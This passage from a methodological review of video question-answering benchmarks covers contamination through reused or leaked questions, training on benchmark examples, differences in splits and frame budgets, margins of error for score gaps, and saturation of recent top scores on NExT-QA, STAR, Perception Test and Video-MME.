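VideoEval-Pro reuses questions from Video-MME and other benchmarks, so an attacker with access to those benchmarks' answers got about 93% of its questions right in multiple-choice form. A model that had memorised Video-MME during training would have a similar advantage on the shared questions. Averaging a model's scores on VideoEval-Pro and Video-MME would also count those questions twice.

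MVBench takes videos and labels from existing datasets, including STAR, Perception Test and CLEVRER, and turns them into multiple-choice questions for its 20 tasks. One question, "What will the person do next?", has options such as taking a shoe or tidying up a blanket, and closely resembles a STAR prediction question. Training on STAR can therefore prepare a model for part of MVBench, even without training on any MVBench questions.

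### What a model trained on

A model's score after training on a benchmark's own examples measures something different from its zero-shot score. Training on such examples raised SeViLA's accuracy by about 16 points on Perception Test and 10 on NExT-QA. Some of that gain may come from better video understanding, and some comes from familiarity with the questions and the usual answers.

Comparisons over time often mix scores from models trained for a benchmark with scores from models that were not. The best NExT-QA models of 2021 and 2023 had trained on its examples, while many recent models are general systems that their developers test without further training. If a general system in 2026 beats a trained one from 2023 by five points, the real progress is probably larger than five points, because the newer system did not get that additional training.

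A general system may have seen a benchmark's training examples as part of a much larger mixture. LLaVA-Video's general video training data, for example, includes training questions from NExT-QA and Perception Test, so the model isn't zero-shot on those two benchmarks even when it is tested without further training. For STAR, there is only a suspicion, reported in *Addressing Blind Guessing*, that SeViLA had trained on it.

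Song and colleagues looked for indirect signs of exposure by searching Dolma, a public collection of training text, for exact copies of the questions. They found 44.3% of the sampled NExT-QA questions, 25.3% of those from Perception Test and 14.0% of those from Video-MME. A short question such as "what is the dog doing" can appear on many web pages by coincidence, so these percentages may overstate how much of each benchmark has leaked. A match also doesn't show that the answer was there, or that a particular model trained on the text.

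Even two zero-shot scores on the same benchmark may come from different questions. *Addressing Blind Guessing* reports Perception Test results on 7,656 publicly available validation items, although the full validation set has 19,140. For NExT-QA, it uses the test set, while other papers use the validation set. A fair comparison over time needs the same split, treatment of training data and frame budget.

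A difference in the number of frames models are given can by itself hide two years of progress. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0% on Video-MME with one frame every one or two seconds. In the 2026 audit, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60% on a sample of the same benchmark with eight frames, 70% with 32 and 81% with 128. Someone who compared the 32-frame result with the 2024 score would conclude that the newer model was worse.

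### How large a lead has to be

Suppose a model scores 80% on Video-MME. If its 2,700 questions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,700) ≈ 1.5 points

But three questions share each video. If r is the correlation between their results, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 2r).

| Correlation within a video | Margin of error (points either way) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
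| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.6 |

In the last row, a model gets the three questions about each video either all right or all wrong, so the overall score is only as precise as one based on 900 independent questions. Scores for the long videos alone have about the same margin of error even if the answers are uncorrelated, because only 900 questions are about long videos.

Requiring a lead larger than the two models' margins added together would be too strict, because both models answer the same questions, and the ones they both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Suppose one scores 82% and the other 80%. If they differ on 270 questions, with the first right on 162 and the second on 108, the two-point lead has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If they differ on 540 questions, the margin is about 1.7 points, barely smaller than the lead. Correlation between answers to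 questions about the same video would widen both margins. Readers can't do this calculation when developers publish only total scores.

By this standard, the 3.1-point lead that Fu and colleagues reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro over GPT-4o in 2024 was probably not just chance, although Gemini's larger frame budget may explain part of the lead.

The averaging method can also affect how systems rank. Song and colleagues compared 1,344 pairs of systems and found that 79, or about 6%, changed order depending on whether every question or every category had equal weight.

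### Recent scores and saturation

The table gives recent high scores, in percent, on the four benchmarks. The scores come from independent tests, a challenge and a results site, and their settings differ too much to compare one row with another.

| | Score | Setting | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, validation questions | 88.4 |
| STAR | 78.6 | Best result listed in June 2026, model not named | – |
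| Perception Test | 91.4 | Three models combined, 2026 challenge | 91.4 |
| Video-MME | 85 | Claude Opus 5, up to 600 frames, sample of 300 questions | – |

NExT-QA no longer separates leading models. The open model PLM-8B has scored 85.7%, a point below Gemini 3.6 Flash, and both are close to the human score. Molmo2-8B scored 85.4% on NExT-QA but 19.0% on Video-Index, where Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8%. The selection exaggerates the gap on Video-Index, but the one-point gap on NExT-QA barely shows that stronger models have any advantage.

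Perception Test's overall score also no longer separates the best systems, since the top two in the 2026 challenge were less than half a point apart. It can still separate weaker models from stronger ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, given 32 frames, scored 70% in the audit, more than 20 points below the challenge winner, although the winner combined several models and had trained on the benchmark.

The gap between models on Video-MME depends on how many frames they are given. Claude Opus 5 led Gemini 3.5 Flash by about 11 points with 32 frames but by only two with 128 (83% to 81%), which is well within the margin of error for 300 questions. Increasing the number of frames from 128 to 600 added two points to Claude's score. The large gap at 32 frames may mean that Claude is better at guessing or inferring what the missing frames contain, which is a different ability from understanding a video it can see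 in full. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69% with 128 frames, so Video-MME still separates small open models from leading ones.

A single result from an unnamed model can't show whether leading models' scores on STAR have converged. Without a human score on the final questions, it is also unclear how far above 78.6% a model could score.
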